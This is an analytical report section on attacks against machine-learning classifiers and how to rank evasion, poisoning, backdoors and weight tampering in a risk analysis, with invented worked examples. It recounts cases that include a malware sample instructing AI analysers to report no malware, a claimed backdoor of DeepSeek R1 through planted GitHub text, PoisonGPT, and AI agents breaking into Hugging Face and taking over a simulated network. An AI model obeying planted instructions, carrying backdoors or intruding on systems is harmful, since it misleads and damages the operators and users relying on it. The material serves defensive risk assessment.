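A tax fraud in China is one of the clearest criminal cases of evasion. Starting in 2018, two people bought high-resolution photographs of faces and the matching identity details on the black market. They animated the photographs so the faces appeared to blink and nod. They then used a modified phone to pass the video to a government tax service as if it came from the phone's camera, and the face check accepted it. The pair issued fake invoices worth more than $70 million through a shell company.

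The attackers had no access to the face matcher's weights and didn't need it. They had more control over the input than someone facing a camera at a border gate, because they could replace the whole picture. A check that the video came from a real camera probably would have stopped them, but a better face matcher might not have.

The other main evidence from real criminals is the set of altered phishing pages described earlier, from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* by Apruzzese and colleagues. Those pages don't show how common evasion is.

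In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI model examining it to report that it had found no malware. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tested. This was an attempted evasion attack by the definition used here, because the instruction was meant to produce a wrong label. The sample looked unfinished, and its author could have been a criminal or somebody experimenting.

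### Researchers who fooled a working product

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's malware detector, which relied heavily on machine learning. They studied how the product scored files and found that it gave unusually favorable scores to a particular video game. They then added strings of text copied from the game to the end of malicious programs, which still ran as before. This worked on close to 90% of the 384 malicious files they tried, and Cylance issued a fix soon afterwards.

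This resembles an attacker who adds business chatter to a phishing message until the toy filter's second feature outweighs the rest. The researchers changed nothing in the detector, but they learned what to add by studying how it worked. They published the method instead of using it against anyone, so the case is little evidence of how often criminals do the same. It does show that evasion worked on a commercial product, not only on a research model.

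A red team at Microsoft did something similar to one of the company's own Azure services. According to PromptRiskDB, the team used the target model and its data to craft adversarial examples offline, submitted them through an exposed interface to check that they worked, and then replayed them against the production system. Anyone monitoring the live service therefore could not have seen most of the work. An outsider would first have had to steal the model, so the exercise is better evidence about insiders and intruders than about ordinary spammers.

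### Poisoning, confirmed and claimed

Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammer groups had tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is unusually good evidence, because the attackers were real criminals, the target was a deployed classifier, and the company that ran it could see the reports arriving. The attackers needed only email accounts. Bursztein described attempts, though, so his account doesn't show that much spam got through.

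The better-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because it had begun to post racist messages. Users had deliberately fed it abuse, but some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. That feature involves no learning, so only part of the episode was poisoning.

Lists of poisoning cases often mix such events with research. INSS (2026), a report from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection (2023), the Pravda network (2014–2025) and a laboratory experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin (2018). Only the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian news sites whose stories some chatbots have repeated, is an operation by a hostile group.

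The LAION work lies in between. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the picture there with a poisoned one, and everybody who later downloads the collection receives it. Researchers calculated that about $60 worth of domains would have given them control of 0.01% of one such collection, but they didn't poison it. MITRE labels this use of domains "demonstrated".

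### Did someone backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening outside the laboratory, and cite a case from 2025. By their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories on GitHub. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its language model R1 on the repositories, and the text created a weakness that let users bypass the model's safeguards.

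If this is right, someone working alone backdoored a leading model without breaking into anything. The claim is plausible because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model at every size they tested. But Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, and establishing the claim would take two further pieces of evidence.

Outsiders can't confirm that the text was in R1's training data, because DeepSeek released the model's weights but not the data. The company's chat service could also search the web, and a page that a model reads while answering a question is part of its input. If R1 got the text that way, the attack was prompt injection and did not change the weights.

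The phrase also has to be tested on a model that never saw the planted text, just as a backdoor experiment has to test the trigger on a clean model. DeepSeek R1 was easy to mislead anyway, so a phrase that gets past its safeguards may work even without planted text. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1 using automated jailbreaks, and it complied with all 50.

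The claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and a risk analysis shouldn't count it as an established incident. Even if it is true, the event was a researcher's demonstration, and it concerned a chatbot's refusals, which are only loosely comparable to a filter's labels.

### The missing case of weight tampering

MITRE's "demonstrated" label means its catalogue had no real incident in which an attacker edited a model's weights to change its answers. There is no publicly confirmed attack of this kind to compare with the Chinese tax fraud, and certainly none on a deployed classifier such as a spam filter or face matcher.

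The broader category "Manipulate AI Model" and "Publish Poisoned Models" are both labeled "realized", but probably because of malware. Pickle files, a common type of model file, can contain code as well as weights, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still turning up there a year later.

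Those attackers controlled a whole model file and could have altered its weights, but they used it to run code on the victim's machine. Another group did much the same in late 2022, when it uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software index. The package had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks, and some users' computers installed it instead. It collected usernames, system settings and files and sent them to the attackers.

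Attackers may have had more use for the victim's computer than for its model's answers. Running code on the computer can also let them do more, such as steal passwords, and they can edit the weights afterwards if they want to. The cases still show that criminals reach places from which they could tamper with weights. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also reached such a place, although the company found no sign that they had altered any public models.

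An incident involving an insider came closer to weight tampering. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models, and it later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. The incident doesn't count as weight tampering in the sense used here, because the intern sabotaged a model still in training and ByteDance said its commercial products weren't affected. It does show that a person with legitimate access may abuse it.

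The best public demonstration is PoisonGPT, from 2023. The French company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model so that it gave a false answer about the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved much as before, so the change would have been hard for users to spot. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original publisher's. Mithril didn't break into the publisher's account or alter anyone's deployed copy, so the experiment tested how carefully people choose downloads more than how well they protect their own weights.

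Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to break into the AI part of a system than to attack it mathematically. An attacker with administrator rights, for example, has little reason to calculate adversarial examples. Breaking in this way isn't an option for someone who can only send an email.

### What practitioners say

Companies don't publish every attack, and surveys only partly fill the gaps because they have so far measured concern about attacks and readiness for them better than the attacks themselves.

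In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Staff at 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The interviewees most often named data poisoning as the attack that would hurt their organisation most. The question was about potential harm, so the answers don't show that any of the organisations had suffered a poisoning attack. The sample is also small and six years old.

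Grosse and colleagues asked more directly about attacks in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), a survey of 139 practitioners. They found no feature of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced a threat, but this may only be because few respondents had anything to report. They did find that respondents who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently. This makes such answers harder to use as evidence of risk, because they partly reflect respondents' prior knowledge.

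The same group's later survey of 271 practitioners, discussed in the first section, found that research assumes too much access. It also found that, for each of the six attacks researchers study most, some practitioners worked with systems in which the attack would be possible. So although unrealistic assumptions are common, a defender can't dismiss a whole type of attack because of them.

According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), 29% of companies say they are fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most companies are unprepared. "AI threats" could also mean anything from deepfakes to leaked chat logs, so the figure doesn't measure how prepared companies are to protect model weights in particular. If most companies do feel unprepared, though, many of them would probably miss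 a careful attack.

There may be no incidence figure for poisoning. Vectra AI's page *Data poisoning* says that none of the analyst reports and surveys checked for it contained one. Vectra AI, another security company, would have had good reason to quote an alarming number if it had found one.

### RAND's scores

Because there is so little data on how often attacks occur, several groups have published judgements instead. Two of these, from the American research organisation RAND, help compare attacks on inputs, training data and weights.

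Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, address AI systems of any type, so the guide covers spam filters as well as chatbots. It scores attacks on two scales. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) sets out the criteria, which amount to the following:

| Score | Difficulty of the attack | Consequence if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little skill or money; tools and data are easy to get | No exposed data or change in the model's behaviour; little effect on users |
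| Moderate | Technical expertise; many queries or much computing; some knowledge of the model | Some exposed data; temporary or limited misbehaviour; loss of trust |
| High | Advanced skills; deep access, for example to the weights; special tools; strong defences to get around | Sensitive data exposed; persistent or targeted misuse; loss of control; a way into further attacks |

RAND's *Model Manipulation* scores that attack as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. The difficulty score is a little surprising, because the criteria treat deep access to a model, "e.g., weights", as a mark of high difficulty. RAND explains that such attacks have become easier because developers rely on open model repositories and have only weak ways to check where a model came from. The score seems to fit an attacker who gets the victim to install a doctored model better than one who flips bits in the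 memory of a guarded server.

RAND also defines the category broadly, so the high score doesn't apply to weight edits alone. The category includes altering, replacing or stealing a trained model, and tampering with its architecture, its configuration or the software around it. The consequences RAND lists include the loss of intellectual property, which results from theft, and the disruption of having to replace and recheck models.

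Neither the difficulty scale nor the consequence scale measures how likely an attack is. Difficulty affects how many people could carry out an attack, but an easy attack may be rare if nobody gains from it. The consequence score applies only once the attack has succeeded.

RAND's other judgement comes from Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability across the components of generative AI systems, from the training data to the interface. They judged training data to be the greatest overall risk, because a weakness that enters there can persist through later versions and deployments. They also describe the interfaces through which users reach a model as major points of exposure, and say that many of the vulnerabilities can only be partly patched.

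The study covers models that generate text or images, which are often trained on enormous amounts of public material, whereas the toy filter might be trained on a few thousand messages labelled by its operator's staff. The finding applies to a classifier only if outsiders can influence its training data, as they can with Gmail's.

### Why Banerjee and Aarne put data first

Banerjee and Aarne focus on national security and cover only the most advanced general-purpose models. They treat data poisoning at two stages as the main danger.

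An attacker can poison the first and largest stage of training, which uses text from the internet, without any access to the developer. But the attacker can't tell whether the poisoned text will survive filtering or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray". Poisoning the later stages, in which developers refine a model on smaller and mostly private collections, usually takes an insider. The insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check these collections less carefully.

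They also doubt that filters will catch well-designed poisoned data. They cite a recent attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another recent attack, neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the training data, because the model learns both by generalising from other examples.

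Direct changes to weights come lower in their ranking because they consider them relatively easy to detect. They give two examples. Setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros behind for anyone to find. Adding random noise to the weights causes a sharp rise in the model's error, which stands out because developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record the error of each one. (Both examples damage the whole model, unlike the targeted edits to FaceNet, which hardly changed its accuracy.)

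They are more worried about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. A swapped model can perform normally on every routine test, and it needn't contain suspicious zeros or noise. To defend against this, they propose signing and checking the weights at every stage of development. This report also counts a swap as weight tampering, since it changes all the weights at once. Their last-place ranking therefore covers crude edits but not every attack that uses write access.

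The likely attackers also depend on the type of model. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely. They expect AI agents with goals of their own to become a threat in the near future. They leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware or stealing a model's weights pays better than corrupting a general-purpose model.

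That reasoning doesn't transfer well to a bank's fraud detector or a tax office's face matcher, where an attacker can profit directly from a wrong answer. The Chinese tax fraud and the phishing pages were both financial crimes.

### What gets counted

Evasion leaves evidence with people outside the company. A phishing message that gets past a filter arrives in someone's inbox, where the victim can report it and an investigator can examine the altered input. If money is stolen, a prosecution may create a public record.

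The evidence of weight tampering is inside the victim's own system, where the victim may never look for it. When a filter with altered weights delivers a message it should have blocked, the error looks like an ordinary mistake. If the attacker changed only the copy in memory, the next restart erases the evidence. A company that discovers the change may prefer to keep it quiet. Poisoning is also hard to detect. INSS notes that an attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions.

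A short calculation shows how little an empty record proves. Suppose that each case of weight tampering has a chance d of becoming publicly confirmed, independently of the others. If there have been N cases, the chance that none of them has come to light is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If d is one half, five cases would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that there have been fewer than five. If d is one in twenty, 50 cases would all stay hidden about 8% of the time, so dozens could easily have occurred even if the record is empty. Nobody knows the value of d, but it's probably low for a careful edit by an insider and much higher for an attack like CoarseHammer that reduces a classifier to guessing.

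Catalogues also depend on who contributes to them. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project in which 16 organisations, including banks, security companies and Microsoft, helped MITRE add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Part of the expansion covered language models and AI agents. New entries reflect what contributors look for as well as what attackers do, so a rise in entries doesn't mean that attacks have risen at the same rate.

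The count of evasion attacks is too low as well. When a detector confidently passes a phishing page, it raises no alert, and a victim who types a password into the page may not discover the theft for months, if ever. Spammers who reword a message until it gets through have little reason to tell anyone how many versions they tried, and hardly anybody would submit something so routine to a catalogue of attacks on AI.

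## How to rank evasion, poisoning and backdoors in a risk analysis

Nobody has good figures on how often attackers tamper with weights, but a company that runs a classifier still has to decide which attacks to spend money defending against. Companies usually decide this with a risk analysis, which lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely each event is and what it would cost.

One way to shorten the list is to leave out evasion by anyone who can already change the weights. The reasoning goes like this:

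1. Whoever can write to a classifier's weights can cause any error they want.
2. They therefore need no crafted inputs.
3. So evasion by such an attacker needs no separate entry in the analysis.

This argument applies only to attackers with write access, so it gives no reason to ignore the far larger number of people who can only send messages. Each of its steps also fails in some cases.

### What write access can't do

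Step 1 is false for an attacker with partial write access. An attacker who could flip only the bit worth 8 in the toy filter's third weight would make the filter stricter. CoarseHammer ruins a model but doesn't let the attacker choose the errors.

It is also false for an attacker who controls all four of the toy filter's numbers. Suppose the attacker wants the filter to pass x = (2, 3, 6) and z = (6, 0, −2) but block a rival's message halfway between them, (4, 1.5, 2). The score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the halfway message always scores the average of the other two, which is currently (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. If x and z both score below 0 and pass, the halfway message does too, so no edit to the four numbers can block it while letting x and z through.

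This rule doesn't apply to a neural network, because its decision boundary can bend. Even so, Zhao and colleagues could force only about ten chosen errors by editing the last layer of their small networks. An attacker who can replace the whole model, including its structure, comes closest to satisfying step 1, because the replacement could look up each message in a list and return the answer the attacker chose for it. The attacker would still have to know the messages in advance.

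Edits also cause errors that the attacker doesn't want. If an edit makes a filter misclassify one ordinary message in 10,000, and the filter handles a million a day, it will make 100 extra mistakes daily, any of which could lead a user to complain.

### When a crafted input still helps

Step 2 holds when the attacker knows the target in advance. For example, a man whose face the attacker has "shattered" in a face matcher can walk past the camera without a disguise. Step 2 fails for a backdoor with a trigger, because somebody has to put the trigger in the input.

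It can also fail when the attacker's plans change. Suppose the attacker has subtracted x/7 from the toy filter's weights so that x scores 0, and a month later wants to send a new message, (5, 0, 1). The original filter would have scored it 6. The tampered filter scores it about 3.7 and still blocks it. The attacker could edit the weights again, but may have lost access by then, and each intrusion gives the defender another chance to notice.

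The attacker can instead craft the message. The edit reduces the length of the shortest change that brings the message to the boundary from 2 to 1.48. In this example, tampering makes evasion easier, but the attacker still needs it.

### The attacker who kept a copy

Step 3 does not account for theft of the weights. Suppose an intruder copies the filter's weights and then edits the deployed version. The company discovers the edit and restores the original file from a signed backup. This ends the tampering, but it also puts back the same weights that the intruder copied. The intruder can now calculate the 2.33-unit change that gets x through and test it without querying the deployed filter.

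OWASP warns that many input attacks become "dramatically easier" when the attacker can see the model's attributes. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* therefore tells companies that train their own models to consider model theft when the model is vulnerable to evasion, even if it has no value as intellectual property.

Retraining the filter may not help much, because the stolen copy can still be a very good surrogate for the new model. Suppose the new weights are (2, −1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, −1, 2). Moving a message in the direction calculated from the old weights still lowers its new score by 2.83 per unit of length, compared with 2.92 for the best possible direction.

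Evasion by someone who once had write access therefore needs its own entry. But if an attacker gets a message through by changing the weights, the analyst should count that loss only under tampering.

### Would an intruder bother with the weights?

The opposite objection is that an intruder who controls the server would not change the weights, because it is easier to bypass the filter, raise the threshold or delete the logs.

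Smith and Ingram describe another option, altering the software that prepares the inputs. Their examples include a changed normalisation step (which puts features on a common scale) and a compromised library that cuts off part of a text. In the toy filter, a line of code that divides the third feature by 3 lowers the score of x from 7 to −1, while z stays blocked at about 4.7 and u stays in the inbox at about −5.3. This has the same effect as lowering the third weight from 2 to 2/3, but it doesn't change the hash of the weights.

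Attackers without a foothold in the system may also prefer simpler methods. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI systems. They found many infeasible to design and deploy because the attacks required too much knowledge or relied on impractical methods. They also pointed to established techniques that don't target the algorithm. Since then, AI agents have made some of the knowledge these attacks require much easier to obtain.

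The objection is convincing for an intruder with administrator rights who is in a hurry. It is weaker for one who wants to stay hidden for months, because a colleague may understand a changed line of code but can't interpret one changed weight among 88 million. It fails for attackers who can reach only the weights, such as a thief with a storage password or a program that flips bits in shared memory.

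A single entry in the risk analysis can cover everyone who gains the ability to change the deployed system, whether they edit the weights, the threshold or the surrounding code. The analyst then doesn't have to predict which method an intruder would choose, but the controls have to cover all of them.

### "Easy to detect"

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights low because they consider them relatively easy to detect, but both of their examples, zeroed weights and random noise, damage the whole model. Small targeted edits are much harder to notice. When Zehavi and colleagues erased one person from a face matcher, the edit added an average of about two errors on 6,000 pairs of other people's photographs. Testing the system on a fresh sample of 6,000 pairs would typically change the error count by about six through chance alone.

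Banerjee and Aarne may still be right about some deployed classifiers, for a different reason. During training, the weights change at every step, so a developer has no fixed hash to compare them with between saved copies. After deployment, the weights shouldn't change at all, and a hash will reveal any edit to the copy it covers. The check only works if someone runs it on a machine that the attacker doesn't control. Ease of detection is therefore a reason to lower the estimated loss from tampering, and so its rank, only at companies that actually check their weights.

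### Ratings that point in different directions

Published ratings of attacks on weights disagree, even though they describe much the same attack. RAND's guide rates model manipulation as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. A Japanese translation of OWASP's 2023 entry on the subject, *ML10:2023 モデルポイズニング (Model Poisoning)*, rates it as easy to exploit (a score of 5) and moderate in technical impact (a score of 3).

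Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions. The OWASP entry describes an attacker who manipulates a model's parameters, but its first recommendation is regularisation, a training technique that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Regularisation might reduce the effect of some poisoned data, but it does not stop an attacker from overwriting the finished model file. The entry also recommends protecting the parameters with cryptography, which does address that attack.

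The numbering is not a good guide either. In its 2023 list of ten machine-learning threats, OWASP puts input manipulation at number 1 and model poisoning at number 10, though it scores model poisoning as easy to exploit. A reader could easily take the order to mean that evasion matters most.

The publishers don't present these ratings as answers for a particular company. The OWASP entry describes its chart as only a sample and says the real risk depends on the system. Hodgson and colleagues designed RAND's guide to help users identify risks specific to their own system and context. A rating can remind an analyst of a forgotten threat, but the analyst has to base the ranking on the system being assessed.

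### Listing the paths

OWASP's overview begins with questions about the system. If a supplier trains the model, the company should consider whether somebody manipulated it before delivery. If the company runs the model itself, it should consider changes to the deployed copy. If the model is a classifier, the company should consider evasion, although OWASP adds that this risk "may be acceptable".

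The answers are easier to compare if the analyst sorts them by the access each attack needs. MITRE treats access to a model as an attacker's goal in its own right, with levels that go up to full knowledge of its internals. For a classifier, five paths cover most of what can go wrong:

| What the attacker can do | Entry in the analysis | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs | Evasion | Reworded messages, altered photographs |
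| Submit inputs and read a stolen copy of the weights | Evasion from a stolen copy | The extra success that the copy makes possible |
| Influence the training data | Poisoning | False labels, and any backdoor planted this way |
| Build or supply the model | Backdoored supply | Hidden behaviour that exists before delivery |
| Change the deployed weights, code or settings | Tampering | Edited weights, moved thresholds, and any backdoor planted this way |

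An analyst can remove an attack path if nobody would gain from it. OWASP contrasts a spammer, who profits from fooling a filter, with a patient who photographs a rash for diagnosis and has no interest in a wrong answer. Context still matters, because a patient hoping for compensation from a restaurant might paint on a rash.

Each loss should appear in only one row of the risk table. Suppose an intruder edits the phishing filter to let through any message containing "qx7" and later sends such a message. An analyst with separate entries for tampering, backdoors and evasion could count this crime three times. If its expected cost is $4,000 a year, it would appear to cost $12,000 and could rank above a threat that costs $9,000. The simplest rule is to file the crime under the access that made it possible, which here is write access.

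AISI Japan notes that an attacker who compromises the whole system can then carry out any kind of attack, including ones that expose data or stop the service. Losses from exposed data or downtime belong in the company's general security analysis. The tampering entry should contain only what the company loses because the classifier gives wrong answers, including the cost of finding and correcting them.

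### Estimating likelihood and loss

For each path, the analyst multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = N × s × L

N is the number of attempts expected in a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss when it does. For a rare event, such as an intruder gaining write access, N is the chance that it happens in a given year.

A company can often estimate N for evasion from its own records, such as the phishing messages that staff report, though these miss the messages that nobody recognised. N is harder to estimate for write access, but the analyst can count the people and programs able to change the weights on their own, look for open registries, and consider who would want to break in. In a RAND report on the theft of model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues group attackers by operational capacity and set out five levels of security. The report covers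 read access, but a break-in that reaches the weights may also give write access.

A company's clean record doesn't prove that its risk is low. If the chance of such a break-in were one in eight each year, the company would still have a 26% chance of going ten years without one, because (1 − 0.125)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

The estimates have to reflect the controls already in place. RAND's tables, which match controls to the threats they reduce, are a useful but incomplete checklist. They list request rate limits as a defence against overuse and related abuses but not against input manipulation, while OWASP considers rate limits a primary control against many attacks on inputs. An analyst who relied on RAND's tables alone would overlook that a company's rate limits slow the search for an adversarial example.

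### A phishing filter

The figures in this case and the next are invented to show how the method works. They already include the effect of existing controls.

A medium-sized company trains its own phishing filter and updates it using messages that employees report.

| Path | Attempts, or chance of access, per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
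| Evasion | 2,000 attempts | 5% | $500 | $50,000 |
| Poisoning | 10% | 30% | $300,000 | $9,000 |
| Tampering | 1% | 20% | $2 million | $4,000 |

The 2,000 attempts are phishing messages that their senders have altered to get past the filter. An attempt succeeds if the message reaches an inbox and somebody hands over money or a password. The average loss of $500 is low because most victims notice quickly and change the password.

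For poisoning, 10% is the chance that somebody seriously tries to feed the filter false reports in a given year, and 30% is the chance that enough of those reports get past the company's checks to weaken the filter. The $300,000 covers the extra phishing that gets through and the work of cleaning the data and retraining.

For tampering, 1% is the chance that an attacker gains write access to the deployed filter during the year. Only 20% of those attackers succeed in changing the filter's answers, because some would rather steal data or demand a ransom, and the company would stop others in time. The $2 million is the loss from a long campaign of invoice fraud that the filter no longer blocks.

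Evasion ranks first, with an expected cost 12.5 times that of tampering. Each successful evasion costs little, but about 100 occur each year.

The table leaves out evasion using a stolen copy of the model. Suppose a thief who sold the weights would raise every phisher's chance of success from 5% to 15%. The additional loss would be 2,000 × 10% × $500 = $100,000 a year. With a 1% chance of such a theft, the expected loss is $1,000. But if the company discovers that somebody has already copied the weights, the 1% no longer applies, and this risk becomes the largest until the company replaces the model with a sufficiently different one.

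### A border gate

The second system compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs at automatic gates. An outside supplier trained the model, and an officer watches the gates.

| Path | Attempts, or chance of access, per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 1% | 50% | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Backdoored supplied model | 0.5% | 50% | $10 million | $25,000 |
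| Evasion | 10 attempts | 0.5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Ten travellers a year try to fool the matcher with make-up, printed glasses or something similar. Each has a 0.5% chance of getting past both the matcher and the officer, so the agency should expect one success every 20 years. The $100,000 is the average cost of wrongly admitting one person, including the investigation.

The chance of write access is 1%, as it is for the filter. The chance of success is 50% because an intruder who reaches a border system is more likely to want to change its answers than one who reaches the filter. The loss is 100 times as large as for evasion because one edit can admit many paying customers, and officials who discover the edit have to recheck everyone the gates admitted while it was in place.

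For the supplied model, 0.5% is the yearly chance that the model in use contains a backdoor that somebody is ready to exploit. The 50% is the chance that they succeed before anyone finds the backdoor.

The order is reversed here, with tampering costing ten times as much as evasion, although an attacker is no more likely to gain write access than in the first case. Tampering would probably have a "high" consequence on RAND's scale in both cases, since both involve persistent, targeted misuse. The scale can't show that tampering ranks last for one system and first for the other.

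The agency should treat $50,000 and $25,000 as roughly equal, because nobody could estimate the chance of a dishonest supplier to within a factor of two.

The officer has a large effect on the ranking. Someone attempting evasion has to wear or hold something that an officer might see, whereas a traveller who benefits from edited weights can look ordinary. If removing the officer raised an evasion attempt's chance of success from 0.5% to 10%, the expected loss from evasion would be 10 × 10% × $100,000 = $100,000, which would move evasion from last place to first.

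### How wrong the estimates can be

The chance of write access is the least certain number in both tables, so it's useful to know how large it would have to be to change the order. Tampering and evasion cost the same when

chance of write access = expected loss from evasion / (s × L)

where s and L are the figures for tampering. For the phishing filter, this gives $50,000 / (20% × $2 million) = 12.5% a year. For the border gate, it gives $5,000 / (50% × $10 million) = 0.1% a year.

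An analyst who doesn't know whether the true figure is 1% or 3% can still judge whether it is above or below 12.5%. A figure of 12.5% would be high for a company that restricts who can change the filter, but it might be realistic for one that keeps the model in an open registry. In a UK AI Security Institute test, an AI model took over a simulated company network for about $168, which is a good reason to try higher figures than past experience would suggest.

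The border agency would have to show that an attacker has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of gaining write access. No incident record could establish this, because even with perfect detection, ruling out a higher probability with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of operation without an incident, added up across all comparable systems. The agency would need to rely on its knowledge of the system's design instead.

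Each threshold comes from changing only one estimate, but several estimates can be wrong at once. If write access to the phishing filter is four times as likely as the company thinks and the loss is also four times as large, the expected loss from tampering rises from $4,000 to $64,000, which is more than the expected loss from evasion.

### Rare and very large losses

Two risks with the same average annual loss can differ in how much they cost from year to year. If the attempts on the phishing filter succeed or fail independently, the company will have between about 80 and 120 successful evasions in most years, costing $40,000 to $60,000, which it can budget for. Tampering at the border also costs $50,000 a year on average, but the agency has a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Over ten years, it has about a 5% chance of at least one such loss.

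This matters most to an organisation that couldn't survive the bad year. If the company with the phishing filter has $1 million in reserves, a $2 million fraud would bankrupt it. In the table, the chance of this is 0.2% a year. The company might reasonably deal with that risk before the evasion that loses it $50,000 a year, or pay an insurer more than the expected loss of $4,000 a year to cover it.

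Expected loss is a good starting point because it puts frequent and rare events on one scale. The analyst can add a second column for the loss in a very bad year, and the people responsible can decide how much weight to give it.

### Failures that happen together

The range of 80 to 120 successes holds only if the attempts are independent, but multiplying the averages works either way. If all 2,000 phishing messages used the same trick and succeeded or failed together, the average loss would still be $50,000, but the company would have a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $1 million. Real attacks lie somewhere between these two cases because phishers copy wording that works, so evasion can also cause a rare but very large loss.

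Failures from weight tampering are almost always correlated, because every machine that loads the altered file makes the same mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a hostile government poisoning a single AI model that writes software. The model then puts security flaws into programs at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the new programs are safe. This scenario involves poisoning a model that writes code, not altering a classifier's weights, but the border agency would face a similar clean-up if 40 crossings had shared one altered face matcher.

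Backups can fail together too. Suppose the agency installs a second matcher and opens the gate only if both agree. If each model has a 0.5% chance of containing a usable backdoor and the two suppliers are unconnected, the chance that both do is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If both matchers come from the same supplier, the chance could be close to 0.5%, in which case the second matcher would add almost no protection against backdoors.

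### What the controls cost

The largest risk isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar. OWASP warns that many controls are expensive and can interfere with a model's normal operation. The company with the phishing filter might be considering these three, again with invented figures:

| Control | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $30,000 | Half of evasion: $25,000 | −$5,000 |
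| Frequent hash checks of the weights in use | $3,000 | 90% of tampering: $3,600 | $600 |
| A second person to review changes to data and model | $5,000 | Half of poisoning and tampering: $6,500 | $1,500 |

Adversarial training prevents the largest loss but isn't worth its cost. It takes $10,000 in staff and computing time, and the hardened filter sends 1,000 more legitimate messages a year to the spam folder, at an average cost of $20 each. A cheaper defence against evasion, such as a warning on messages from new senders, might well pay for itself.

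The review is the best choice because it works on two paths. For models in products sold to others, RAND's tables list a similar control, documenting and reviewing changes to training data, code and settings, as a defence against data poisoning, compromised suppliers and model poisoning.

When two controls address the same path, their benefits overlap. With the review in place, the expected loss from tampering is only $2,000, so the hash checks would save $1,800 and cost $3,000. Either control is worth buying alone, but buying both is worse than buying only the review.

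The same hash checks could save the border agency far more than they cost. Suppose the $10 million loss from tampering builds up evenly over a year, and a check would reveal the edit within a day. The loss from an edit would then fall to about $27,000, which would reduce the expected yearly loss from $50,000 to less than $150. But if the intruder can disable the check half the time, the expected yearly loss is still about $25,000. The agency would therefore gain more from moving the check to separate hardware than from running it every hour.

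### Which threat comes first

Evasion is likely to rank first when many outsiders can submit inputs, retrying takes almost no money or effort, and each wrong answer earns them money. These conditions hold for most spam and phishing filters, and for fraud detectors that anyone with a bank account can test. Evasion is more serious when the classifier's answer triggers an action without a human check. It ranks lower when people can submit only a few inputs under supervision or gain nothing from a wrong answer.

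Poisoning ranks first when a system learns from data that outsiders supply and nobody checks closely. In the phishing example, it would overtake evasion if the annual chance of a serious poisoning attempt rose from 10% to more than 56%. The chance could plausibly be that high for a public email service, where spammers can create accounts and report messages in bulk. A filter that learns only from a few thousand messages labelled by trusted staff is much less exposed to outsiders, though one of those staff could still poison it.

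Tampering should rank first when one altered model would cause very large losses and the inputs are hard to exploit. Border gates meet both conditions, and a system that clears staff to enter a secure building might too. The case for ranking it first is stronger if many people can change the weights on their own, if strangers can run programs on the same machine, or if nobody compares the weights in use with a trusted copy.

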